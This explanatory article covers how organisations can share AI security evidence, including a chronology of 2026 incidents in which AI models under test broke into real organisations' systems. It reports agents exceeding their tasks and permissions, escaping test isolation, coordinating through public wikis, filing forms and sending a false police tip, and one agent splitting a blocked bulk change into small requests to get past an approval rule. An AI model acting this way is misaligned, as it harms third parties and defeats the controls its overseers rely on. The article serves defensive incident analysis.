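# Sharing AI security evidence between organisations: failures, controls and verified fixes

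## What security evidence is and why organisations would share it

Security evidence is a record of what failed in a computer system, which safeguards worked or failed, or how someone tested a fix, with enough detail for another organisation to act on it. Organisations that build or run AI systems can make such records when something goes wrong or when they notice a near miss. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), operational knowledge remains inside individual companies, which have no widely adopted framework for exchanging it in confidence. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a draft scheme intended to provide one.

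AI agents have broadened the subject. An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it carry out a series of actions, such as searching a database, sending an email or running a program, and choose each step from the result of the last. An agent that errs can enter or alter other systems and keep going for a long time, whereas a chatbot that errs produces a bad answer. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, involved 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to an SC Media commentary by Rune Kvist-Dattani and Rajiv Dattani, co-founders of the company AIUC.

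### An agent in the payroll system

An invented company, Marlow Freight, has an AI agent that answers customers' questions about late deliveries. It is supposed to read the shipment database and send email. One night it cannot find a delivery, searches more widely, and reaches the payroll system, which its account also has permission to open. It reads several hundred salary records before an employee shuts it off in the morning. Nobody attacked Marlow, and all the software worked as documented.

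That is an *incident*, an event in which someone or something accesses, disrupts or misuses a system without authorisation. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but caused no harm. Marlow would have had a near miss if a safeguard had made the payroll system refuse the agent, or if, by luck, the system had been down for maintenance. Only the refusal would have shown Marlow that it has a safeguard worth keeping.

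A *control* is a safeguard meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. Marlow had limits on the agent's account, a monitor that raises an alert when an account behaves oddly, and a filter on outgoing mail. The filter stopped the one message into which the agent had pasted a salary figure. The other problems that night were *control failures*, cases in which a control was absent, wrongly set up, bypassed or too slow. An administrator had copied the agent's permissions from an older account that needed access to payroll. The monitor sent its alert at two in the morning to a mailbox that nobody opens before nine. Marlow had never put a network barrier between customer service and payroll.

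*Verification* is a test of whether a repair removes the failure that prompted it, together with the test's result. After Marlow narrows the account's permissions, it doesn't yet know whether the failure is fixed. To find out, it gives the agent the same search again, along with a few other tasks that might lead it to payroll by a different route, and records what happens each time.

European law has nearly the same pair of terms. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), the cybersecurity law known as NIS 2, defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. It defines a near miss as an event that could have done so "but that was successfully prevented from materialising or that did not materialise", as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 6 Definitions*. A near miss can therefore be an event that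 a safeguard stopped or one that was avoided by luck.

AI policy often uses the word incident in another sense. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* defines AI incidents as actual harms and AI hazards as potential dangers. An agent that enters an empty test database without authorisation has therefore caused a security incident, but at most a hazard under the OECD's definitions. The difference matters legally because the duty to report serious incidents under the EU's AI Act depends on harm and not on compromise, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper that draws on 23 experts from universities and industry. A weakness in an agent therefore falls outside that duty unless it causes a kind of harm the Act lists.

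### What companies already exchange

Companies exchanged security information long before they had agents. Much of it consists of *indicators*, technical signs of a known attack. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives examples such as the network address of a server that attackers are thought to control, the fingerprint of a malicious file and the subject line of a malicious email. A company that receives an indicator loads it into its security tools, which then block or flag whatever matches. The other main types of information in the manual are descriptions of how attackers behave, security alerts, longer intelligence reports, and recommended settings for security tools.

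Under *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, a practice that *FLARE-AI* (2026) traces back three decades, the person who finds a software flaw tells the product's maker privately and publishes it after an agreed time. The flaw gets an identifier in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The maker ships a patch, and scanning tools show each customer which machines still need it.

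US industries pool such information through member bodies called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, or ISACs, which go back to a presidential directive of 22 May 1998. In the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), Bill Clinton told officials to encourage the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power, banking and telecommunications, to create one. It was to be a single centre for the private sector, designed by industry, possibly on the model of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, with no regulatory or law-enforcement role. Industry instead built separate centres. The telecommunications ISAC dates to early 2000, according to a fact sheet from NSTAC, the president's advisory committee on telecommunications, and many other sectors set up their own, as IT Law Wiki's *Information Sharing and Analysis Center* records. The other forerunner is NASA's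 Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes voluntary, confidential reports of errors and near misses.

Marlow's bad night would have given an exchange of indicators and flaws nothing to carry.

| Kind of record | What Marlow could supply | What another organisation could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Nothing: there was no attacker | Block or flag a match |
| Software flaw | Nothing: no product was defective | Install the maker's patch |
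| What failed | The copied permissions, the missing barrier, the unread alert | Look for the same gaps |
| Which control worked | The filter on outgoing mail | Adopt the control, or keep it |
| How the fix was tested | The repeated search, the other tasks and their results | Run the same tests on its own agent |

Older exchanges already include some information about controls. Johnson and colleagues count the findings of incident analyses as threat information, and a recommended tool setting is a form of advice about a control. But advice to use a setting is different from a report of whether it worked against a particular agent on a particular occasion. Kvist-Dattani and Dattani, writing in SC Media, ask for a report of how the incident happened and which safeguards failed, so that other companies can test whether their agents are exposed too. Such a report is also more awkward to share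 than an indicator, which describes an attacker, or a flaw, which describes a product, because it describes the internal workings of the organisation that wrote it.

### Failures without a patch or a signature

No supplier could have sold Marlow a patch, because the weakness lay in the combination of account, tools, network reach and approval settings. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, call this kind of weakness an agentic posture vulnerability. It is a lasting set-up in which an agent doing its expected kind of work can cause a serious effect that exceeds its task, that no check precedes, or that nobody could properly trace afterwards. Each part of the set-up may behave exactly as documented, so there is no defective version to replace.

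In one example, three developers on an unnamed software team had switched off the step in which a coding agent asks for approval before each command, because the interruptions slowed them down. The same machines held credentials for the company's live databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from live systems. The tables were scratch copies that the developers had recently made and intended to rebuild, so the company lost no data and, by its own criteria, had no incident. The deletions were hardly a near miss either, since they were part of the work. A log of incidents would therefore have omitted them, even though nothing in the set-up would have distinguished a scratch table from a vital one before the command ran.

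This is one case, reported by people with a commercial interest. Salomon and colleagues work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for coding agents. They cannot release the underlying logs, and they say the case does not show how common such set-ups are.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that agent failures often come with "no signature to match and no fix to deploy". A signature is a fixed pattern, such as a file fingerprint or a particular command, that security software searches for. Agent failures often lack one because an agent chooses its steps as it goes. The same weakness can lead to an altered database one day and a leaked password the next, and a rule that catches the database command will miss the password leak. Pustozerova and colleagues add that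 an agent can fail even when every part works as expected, purely because of how the parts interact while it runs, and under conditions that may never have existed during testing.

Krell's qualifier "often" is needed because agent products also contain ordinary flaws. Salomon and colleagues cite two from 2025, one in Anthropic's Claude Code and one in the Zed code editor, each with a CVE identifier and a patch. Not everyone accepts that AI weaknesses are a separate kind of weakness. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, treats the question as open and describes the opposing view, that how a failure happens matters less than whether it breaks a security property. On that view, Marlow had a very old problem, an account with too many permissions. Salomon and colleagues would largely agree. They do not claim that there is a new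 root cause, only that a record should stay open until someone has changed the set-up and tested it again.

It is easier to show that disclosure procedures have gaps than that AI failures differ in kind from conventional vulnerabilities. MITRE has recognised some CVEs for machine learning, but *FLARE-AI* describes a disclosure system without precedent for many such cases, and 36% of the vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* have no disclosure channel. Someone who finds a flaw in an agent product can report it through the vendor's channel, if there is one. When a failure comes from how a customer set up the agent, it is not obvious whom to tell, because the people best placed to use the information are other customers.

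### The argument for sharing

The case for sending it to them anyway rests on four premises:

1. Organisations run similar models, tools and suppliers.
2. A failure at one is therefore likely at others.
3. Each organisation sees too few failures to learn from its own.
4. A usable record costs less than a second incident.

The easiest of these claims to accept is that organisations run similar systems. Kvist-Dattani and Dattani assert it in SC Media, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes the related point that a vulnerability in one AI system often affects several others along the supply chain. If records state the model, its version, the tools and the suppliers, whoever pools them can easily check the claim by counting the overlaps. However, the count cannot show whether the overlaps matter. Marlow, for example, may share its model with a thousand companies, but its failure came from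 permissions that one administrator copied.

There is less evidence that organisations' systems fail in similar ways than that they are built from similar parts. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, an essay on the OECD's AI site, calls the evidence that attacks transfer "still developing". It says some attacks adapt from one harmful task to another and, in some cases, from one model to another. The essay has stronger evidence on shared training data. It cites 2025 work by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which as few as 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes, and documents posted in public can end up in many developers' training data. For deployed agents, Pustozerova and colleagues list how to tell whether an incident generalises as an open research question. The most direct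 way to find out is for one organisation to write up its failure as a test, for others to run the test on their own agents, and for someone to count how many fail. If few do, most records describe problems specific to the organisation where they occurred.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the claim that each organisation sees too few failures. Suppose a control wrongly lets an agent through once in every 200 attempts, and one company's agents meet the control 50 times a year. The company has about a 78% chance (0.995^50) of seeing no failures that year, in which case it will probably conclude that the control is sound. Forty such companies would together see 2,000 attempts and, on average, ten failures, which is enough to notice if they have all set up the control in much the same way.

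Counts of real AI security incidents are scarce. Pustozerova and colleagues find a large academic literature on attacks against AI but relatively few documented incidents in operation. One reason they give is that attackers still prefer cheaper methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. Another possible reason is that many incidents go undisclosed. Krell, in Infosecurity Magazine, expects the most valuable records to come from near misses, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. Yearly counts of incidents and near misses per organisation would help show whether a single organisation sees too few to learn from on its own. The answer may well depend on size. A developer that runs thousands of agents could learn a good deal from its own logs, but a freight company could not.

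The comparison of costs is the least certain of the four. Johnson and colleagues say that taking part requires staff, tools, common formats, legal review, protection for sensitive details in the logs, and time to check what arrives before acting on it. They don't estimate what any of this would cost, and they warn that outside information is useful only to the extent that the recipient is equipped to use it. A fair test would compare the hours that organisations spend writing and reading records with their losses from repeated incidents, and would count how many records led a recipient to change anything.

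Even if the result were favourable, the company that writes a record might not be the one that benefits. Marlow does the work of writing its record and bears the embarrassment, while the incident it prevents would have happened to some other company. Johnson and colleagues observe that organisations which act on shared information give some protection even to those that ignored it, since attackers then have fewer ways in. A record can therefore be worthwhile for an industry as a whole but not for the company that writes it, in which case each company does best by reading everyone else's records and contributing none.

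## What was disclosed, and when, in the AI test incidents of 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their AI models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Most of these tests measure how well a model can attack computers. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The testers switch off some of the public version's safeguards to find out what the model can do, and they usually rely on the test environment to keep it away from real systems.

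The table uses the organisations' own dates where they gave them. These come chiefly from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which was published with a longer technical report. OpenAI (2026) covered two further cases in a post of 4 August. The date for Meta comes from Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and the date for Google comes from Willison's *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026), a running list that quotes statements and press reports. The October dates come mainly from *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), an article in the partisan outlet PJ Media. The article cites the State Department and the Philadelphia police.

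| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to the affected party | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face 16 July; OpenAI 21 July, full report 26 August |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of three reached) | 30 July |
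| OpenAI model enters a website | No date given | Irregular, a testing firm, told OpenAI on 29 July | Yes, no date given | 4 August |
| OpenAI and Anthropic models in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | 25–28 July | 28 July | No date given; AISI told OpenAI on 3 August | 4 August |
| Meta model enters a company | No date given | No date given | No date given | 5 August |
| Google model enters three companies | May | Known to Google in July | No date given | 18 September |
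| OpenAI agents attack RubyGems, a software registry | May | No date given | No date given | September, by outside researchers |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | June | Known to OpenAI in August | 10 September | Public by 6 October |
| OpenAI agents on Wikimedia sites | From 12 May | Wikimedia's own search | Not applicable | By 7 October, by Wikimedia |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
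| Anthropic model files 20 US visa forms | Accounts differ | No date given | 8 October | 9 October |

The Medicare and visa form rows are less certain than the others. Willison quotes a report from the Australian parliament in which OpenAI's chief strategy officer describes monitoring added since the Medicare breach, but the quotation doesn't confirm any of the dates. PJ Media cites a State Department official who dates 19 of the visa forms to August 2025 and one to May 2026, whereas HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one to May 2026 and 19 to August 2026.

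Some delays arose because nobody had noticed the incident, and others because a company knew about it and did not disclose it straight away. Anthropic's earliest case went unnoticed for about three months, but the company published six days after finding it. The false tip about an unsolved murder, which was stopped by a spam filter, went unnoticed for 72 days, and Anthropic took another nine to tell the police. Google knew about its cases for at least seven weeks before it confirmed them. A reporting scheme can directly shorten only the time between finding an incident and telling others, although it may also give someone a reason to look for incidents.

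### How one disclosure led to the next

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its test environment, and it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had collected. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) recounts from an OpenAI talk that the company asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Indicators connected the two investigations within a day in this case, although they would have been useless to Marlow Freight.

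OpenAI's public admission on 21 July is the clearest case of one disclosure prompting another company to search. Anthropic says it began reviewing its own logs on 23 July because of the admission, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It went through 141,006 test runs and within a day had found six in which a model got into a real organisation's systems. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

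Anthropic notified Irregular, which had supplied the test environment, on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case. The timing suggests that the first notice led to the second, but neither company says so, and Irregular was already running its own investigation by then. Google also learned of its cases in July. These private notices did not lead Meta or Google to publish unprompted. Meta confirmed its case after the news site The Information reported it, according to Fortune (2026), and Google confirmed its cases when the Wall Street Journal contacted it.

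AISI's own security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days into the tests, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour. After outside researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages through public wikis, Wikimedia checked its own sites for the same activity. It found edits, heavy traffic and some failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool.

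Anthropic began its July review by looking for cases as serious as the three it had reported, then widened the search to include milder behaviour and tests with deliberate internet access. Most of the cases it published on 9 October came from the wider search. They included attempts to gain access to a range of government websites, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026).

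Meta's case prompted a Senate letter on 7 August that called for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies that they must disclose incidents immediately. PJ Media points out that its statement included no penalty for companies that fail to do so.

### Four developers and one testing firm

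Irregular ran the tests in the cases that Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed, and in one of the two that OpenAI described on 4 August. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that the models were told they had no internet access, when they did. OpenAI also says that Irregular told it about related incidents involving other developers in the same environment. The Hugging Face intrusion began in OpenAI's own environment, and AISI ran its tests itself.

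These incidents are good evidence that organisations depend on the same suppliers, which is one premise of the argument for sharing. Four competitors had the same weakness, and none could have learned from its own records that the others had it too. The incidents are weaker evidence that such failures are widespread. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* warned that two disclosures in nine days did not make an industry pattern. Two more developers have since disclosed incidents, but if one faulty set-up caused all the Irregular cases, they are closer to a single failure than to four independent ones.

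The number of victims is unclear from the published cases. Anthropic's most serious case began because a fictional target had the same name as a real website, and OpenAI describes the same coincidence in its own Irregular case. Neither company names the site, so outsiders can't tell whether the two developers' models broke into the same company or two different ones. A shared case number would show whether the victim was the same without naming it.

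The companies also disagree about responsibility. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and says either side could have caught it. Meta blames a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement quoted in *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing* (Paganini, 2026). If Meta is right, Irregular's other customers need to ask Irregular for a repair, but if Anthropic is right, any developer that uses an outside tester should check the connection for itself.

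As a common supplier, Irregular was also the obvious company to warn affected customers, because it could contact them all without any of them having to confide in a competitor. But it could only pass on what it knew, and according to Anthropic, neither company noticed the open connection until Anthropic went back through its logs in July.

### What an earlier report could have changed

OpenAI had signs of trouble before July. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages through a shared internal service and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same service, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The service failed on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security incident, made repairs on 5 and 6 July, and resumed its tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again, and by 11 July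 they had entered Hugging Face's systems.

In July, Anthropic took two days to start searching its logs and one more to find its cases. If OpenAI had sent other developers a short notice at the end of May, saying that agents in a closed test environment had reached the internet and that everyone should search their logs, Anthropic, working at the same speed, would have found the April case by early June. Irregular's other customers could have heard within days. Google's case in May would probably still have happened. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written OECD summary, dates Anthropic's cases between April and July, so some of them might have been prevented.

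That estimate is generous because Anthropic was reacting to a public break-in at a well-known company. A notice about odd behaviour with no victim would have seemed much less urgent. OpenAI's own responders had comparable information on 27 June and let the test continue.

Hugging Face might also have helped OpenAI sooner. Its post of 16 July mentions indicators but lists none. If Hugging Face had already found the OpenAI server name by then and had shared it privately, OpenAI could have recognised its own system up to four days earlier. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but the warning could have reached OpenAI before 19 July, when OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

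An exchange between companies would have done little about the main failure at OpenAI, which was that the May observations did not reach the people who handled the July outage. OpenAI says the significance of the messages between agents was "not apparent to the leaders responsible" at the time. Having to write a report for outsiders might have forced someone to put the observations together, but the team that saw the behaviour in May might not have thought it worth reporting.

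Of these incidents, AISI's most strongly suggests that publication is not enough. Its tests began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's admission. In 19 instances across 122 attempts, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it aimed at real people, though AISI knows of no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, so a warning to check that the environment was closed would not have applied. A warning to spell out what the agent may do online would have been more relevant, because AISI's instructions named the networks to attack and several systems to leave alone but did not fully explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. Anthropic made a related point about clear limits in its report of 30 July, two days after AISI had stopped the tests.

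If the 19 visa forms were submitted in August 2025, they came before every disclosure in the table. If they were submitted in August 2026, they came after Anthropic's own account of what it had learned from its earlier cases, and another company's report would have added little to that account.

OpenAI could disclose one part of the Hugging Face case through an existing channel, by reporting software flaws to the vendor. The agents had exploited flaws in software made by JFrog, and OpenAI reported the first of them to JFrog on 6 July, before the intrusion. According to Willison, JFrog's later release notes list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI staff. JFrog's other customers could therefore install a repaired version without knowing about the AI tests. No such channel existed for Irregular's open connection, because it was a fault in one firm's set-up.

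### What the published reports contained

Only some of the disclosures amount to incident reports. Another organisation could use four of them to examine a cause or copy a repair.

| Report | Cause | Failed controls | Repairs | Proof of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | A malicious dataset exploited weaknesses in data processing | None listed | Closed the weaknesses, rebuilt machines, replaced credentials, sped up alerts | None |
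| Anthropic, 30 July | A misunderstanding left internet access open | No check of the connection, no live monitoring, too little review of logs | Mostly plans for more monitoring and closer checks on vendors | None |
| OpenAI, 4 August | An open connection at Irregular; deliberate internet access at AISI | Isolation; rules on internet use | Irregular says it added safeguards; OpenAI plans to review outside testing | None |
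| OpenAI, 26 August | Unknown software flaws, impossible tasks, and models that persisted and cooperated | Isolation, shared credentials, monitoring, escalation of alerts | A long list, partly unfinished | Preliminary experiments by OpenAI |

Meta's statement discloses far less. Huo (2026) calls it very brief and vague in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, a radio report for NPR. The parts quoted in the press mention Irregular and the misconfiguration but don't name the company that Meta's model entered. Google told the Wall Street Journal that its cases did not warrant disclosure because the model had caused no harm and had withdrawn once it established that the targets were real. Google was applying a test of harm, like the OECD's, but all three cases were still security incidents.

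The most detailed reports were also useful to people outside the companies. Hugging Face published a fuller technical timeline on 27 July, and the security vendor Elastic matched its stages to rules that customers can switch on to detect similar activity. On the same day the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of heads of security had reviewed. Neither publication measures whether anyone's defences improved as a result.

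OpenAI's August report comes closest to testing a fix. It states that the monitoring OpenAI now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The report gives no false-alarm rate with this claim, so a reader can't tell whether staff would have trusted the alert. In a separate preliminary experiment, the instructions and software that customers use cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than one per cent of the baseline. This is encouraging for customers, but OpenAI deliberately leaves those safeguards out of its cyber evaluations, so the result is little evidence of whether the rebuilt test environment would contain agents.

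The research organisations METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page analysis at OpenAI's request, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the observations in May, the alert in June and the repairs of 5 and 6 July. Advisers at the security research firm IANS object more broadly in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) that the report leaves open which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

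In its October post, quoted by HuffPost Greece, Anthropic committed to extend a ban on live internet access to cover all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring reliably detect this kind of behaviour. Anthropic would have to publish the test as well as the outcome for another company to rely on that confirmation.

OpenAI's first repair was to rebuild the shared service on 6 July. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses then failed, so anyone who checked only that day could reasonably have recorded the repair as working. Less than two days later, another attempt succeeded.

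## Recording a failure so that others can use it

Suppose Marlow Freight, the invented company with the payroll incident, has a near miss a few months later. An employee asks its booking agent why a carrier is holding one parcel. The agent reads the carrier's help page, which advises customers to cancel and rebook held shipments by the batch. It then asks the booking system to do that for all 340 shipments in the parcel's batch. The system refuses, because a change to more than 20 shipments needs a person's approval. Marlow sends other freight companies this notice:

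> An AI agent attempted an unauthorised bulk change. Our safeguards prevented it, no customer lost a booking, and we have since strengthened our controls.

The notice is accurate, but nobody can act on it. Another company can't tell whether it runs the same model, whether its own safeguards would have blocked the request, or what to test. Marlow has most of the missing information on the day of the near miss, but some of it may be gone by the next morning.

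### Saving evidence before it disappears

The carrier could rewrite its help page at any time, so Marlow should save a copy at once. In SC Media, Kvist-Dattani and Dattani recommend keeping the web pages, files and other outside material that an agent encountered, along with the log of its actions. Without that copy, nobody can later establish whether the carrier's advice prompted the bulk change or the agent would have attempted it anyway.

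An agent's context can vanish even sooner. The context is everything the model has available when it picks its next step, such as its standing instructions, the employee's request and whatever it has just read. Pustozerova and colleagues say manipulated context may exist only while the agent is running, so they recommend storing all of it in tamper-resistant form. They would also keep the agent's messages, its written reasoning, everything it read from or wrote to memory, and each tool call with the reply. The memory records matter because somebody can plant a misleading note weeks before the agent acts on it. The logging rules in the EU's AI Act require logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short to catch such a slow attack, and they don't prescribe fields for tool calls or memory.

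Model suppliers may delete their part of the evidence much earlier. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. If Marlow noticed its near miss in the sixth week, the supplier might already have deleted the records. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases through a user's account, but this makes users' data less private. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that a company deploying an AI system may not be able to monitor everything its users put into the context.

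### Rebuilding what happened

Marlow then has to put the events in order, which is difficult if the agent's logs come from several machines whose clocks disagree. Many of the entries also need translating, for example from "clicked at this point on the page" to "pressed the approve button", so that a recipient can understand them and check them against a rule.

The log may also be wrong. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent could alter it, and even in normal operation an agent's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its actions. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a cross-check in which the agent records its own plans and steps while three separate programs capture its tool traffic, commands and file changes. Another program scores how well the two versions agree. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes recording software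 for agents, argues for cryptographic protection too, since without it a tampered trace looks exactly like a genuine one. A recipient has no access to Marlow's machines, so without some check of this sort it has to take the whole sequence on trust.

Pustozerova and colleagues want a record to show both what an agent could do and what it did. Marlow's agent could cancel any shipment in the company, and it tried to cancel 340. Marlow needs to report both facts so that readers know that the permission was excessive and that an agent tried to use it. Marlow also needs to state whose identity the agent was using. If the agent had been working through the employee's account, the remedy might be to change how employees lend agents their access.

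The list of controls comes next. Kvist-Dattani and Dattani want to know whether earlier testing flagged the behaviour, whether monitoring caught it, and what people did with any warning. Marlow should name every control that ought to have acted, including those that did nothing. Readers of Hugging Face's post of 16 July had to infer the failed controls from its account of the attack. Marlow should also list the controls that worked. Otherwise another company might drop an approval rule that its staff find annoying, without knowing that the same rule had saved Marlow 340 bookings.

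A record of a failure has to describe the configuration in more detail than the model's name. "We use GPT-4o" would have been of little help in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made the model excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which thought that several changes that each seemed beneficial might have combined to produce the problem. A usable record therefore gives the model's version, the settings that affect randomness, the agent's standing instructions and the versions of its tools. Marlow may not know all of this, because suppliers can change a model's weights or routing without notice, as *NovaFabric* points out. In that case, Marlow should give the date and time and state what it doesn't know.

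### Removing secrets without spoiling the record

The full log contains customers' names, shipment numbers and the credentials that the agent used. Ezell and colleagues recommend sharing redacted extracts and keeping the full logs for investigators who ask for them. Another reason to share only extracts, according to Pustozerova and colleagues, is that an attacker could provoke an incident just to make the victim disclose confidential information in its report.

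Crude redaction can hide connections that a recipient needs to see. If Marlow blacks out every shipment number, a recipient can't tell that the parcel the employee asked about was among the 340. Consistent substitutes such as "shipment A" preserve the connection, but they don't guarantee anonymity. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that pseudonyms or aggregation had supposedly made safe. A competitor may also know which freight company had 340 shipments stuck at one depot that afternoon.

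Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing narrative text with fixed categories, each broad enough to contain several reports. That would protect Marlow better, but a category such as "excessive action, booking system" would leave the record with little more detail than the original notice.

### The near miss as a full record

Before sharing anything, Marlow repeats the task 20 times on a test copy of the booking system, using the saved help page. It then runs the task 20 more times with the carrier's advice deleted from the page.

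| Field | Marlow's entry | Cost to the recipient if Marlow omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Near miss; no sign of an attacker | May waste time looking for an intruder |
| Task | Find out why the carrier is holding shipment A | Can't tell that the agent exceeded its task |
| Sequence | 14:02 request; 14:03 agent reads help page; 14:05 lists 340 shipments; 14:06 asks to cancel and rebook them; system refuses | Doesn't know at which step to intervene |
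| Outside content | Copy of the help page as the agent received it | Can't repeat the test after the carrier edits the page |
| Configuration | Model version, settings, standing instructions, tool versions | Can't tell whether its own agent is comparable |
| Permissions | The agent's own account, which could cancel any shipment | May overlook the same excess in its own accounts |
| Control that held | Approval rule for changes to more than 20 shipments | Doesn't know what to adopt or keep |
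| Control failures | Agent ignored an instruction to deal only with the parcel in question; no limit on which shipments it could change; alert for refused requests switched off | Doesn't know which gaps to look for |
| Repeat runs | With the advice: bulk change attempted in 6 of 20 runs, once through smaller requests that the approval rule allowed. Without it: 0 of 20 | May try once, see nothing and conclude that it is safe |
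| Redactions | Names, shipment numbers, credentials | Can't distinguish a deletion from a gap in the evidence |
| Unknown | Whether the supplier changed the model before the repeat runs | May trust the comparison too much |

In one of the 20 repeat runs, the agent made the same change in small pieces and the approval rule did not stop it. Marlow could not have learned of this weakness from the near miss alone, in which the rule appeared to work perfectly. A company that copied the rule after reading only about the near miss would have copied the weakness too.

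A recipient can also use these counts to work out how many times to repeat the task. If the agent fails in 30% of runs, a company that tries the task three times has a 34% chance (0.7³) of seeing no failure. After ten tries the chance is about 3%. Marlow's 30% is a rough estimate, since six failures in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%. At 12%, the chance of seeing no failure in ten runs would be more than a quarter.

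The comparison with the edited page is stronger. If the advice made no difference, the chance of all six failures falling among the runs that included it would be about 1%. That is good evidence about Marlow's agent on Marlow's test system. Another company would need to do its own runs, and showing that a repair works would require further tests.

### Twelve places to send a report

*FLARE-AI*, a paper led by researchers at MIT, Northeastern, Harvard and Hugging Face, compares 12 systems that might receive such a record. Google and Anthropic run one each and OpenAI runs two. Three more come from security bodies: the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the research corporation MITRE. The others are three public databases of AI failures (AVID, AIID and AIAAIC), Mozilla's bug bounty platform 0DIN, and an OECD framework that some countries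 use internally but that has no public form. The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in the summer of 2025.

They found five problems:

- Many AI researchers did not know that the channels existed, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic.
- The systems accept different kinds of problem and describe them in incompatible vocabularies.
- They collect very different amounts of information, from seven fields on OpenAI's security form to 53 on MITRE's. Most collect only the name of the model, although developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the product through which the reporter used it, and the location.
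- Reports seldom travel beyond the organisation that first receives them.
- Few systems offer guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess as evidence.

The paper reports "little evidence" that AI developers publish reports or pass them to competitors, even when competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Eight of the 12 systems, including the developers' security programmes, do have some process for sharing or coordination, but telling an affected supplier or a government is evidently different from telling a rival. A survey of forms can't rule out private exchanges, however, because it would miss communications like Irregular's notice to OpenAI in July 2026.

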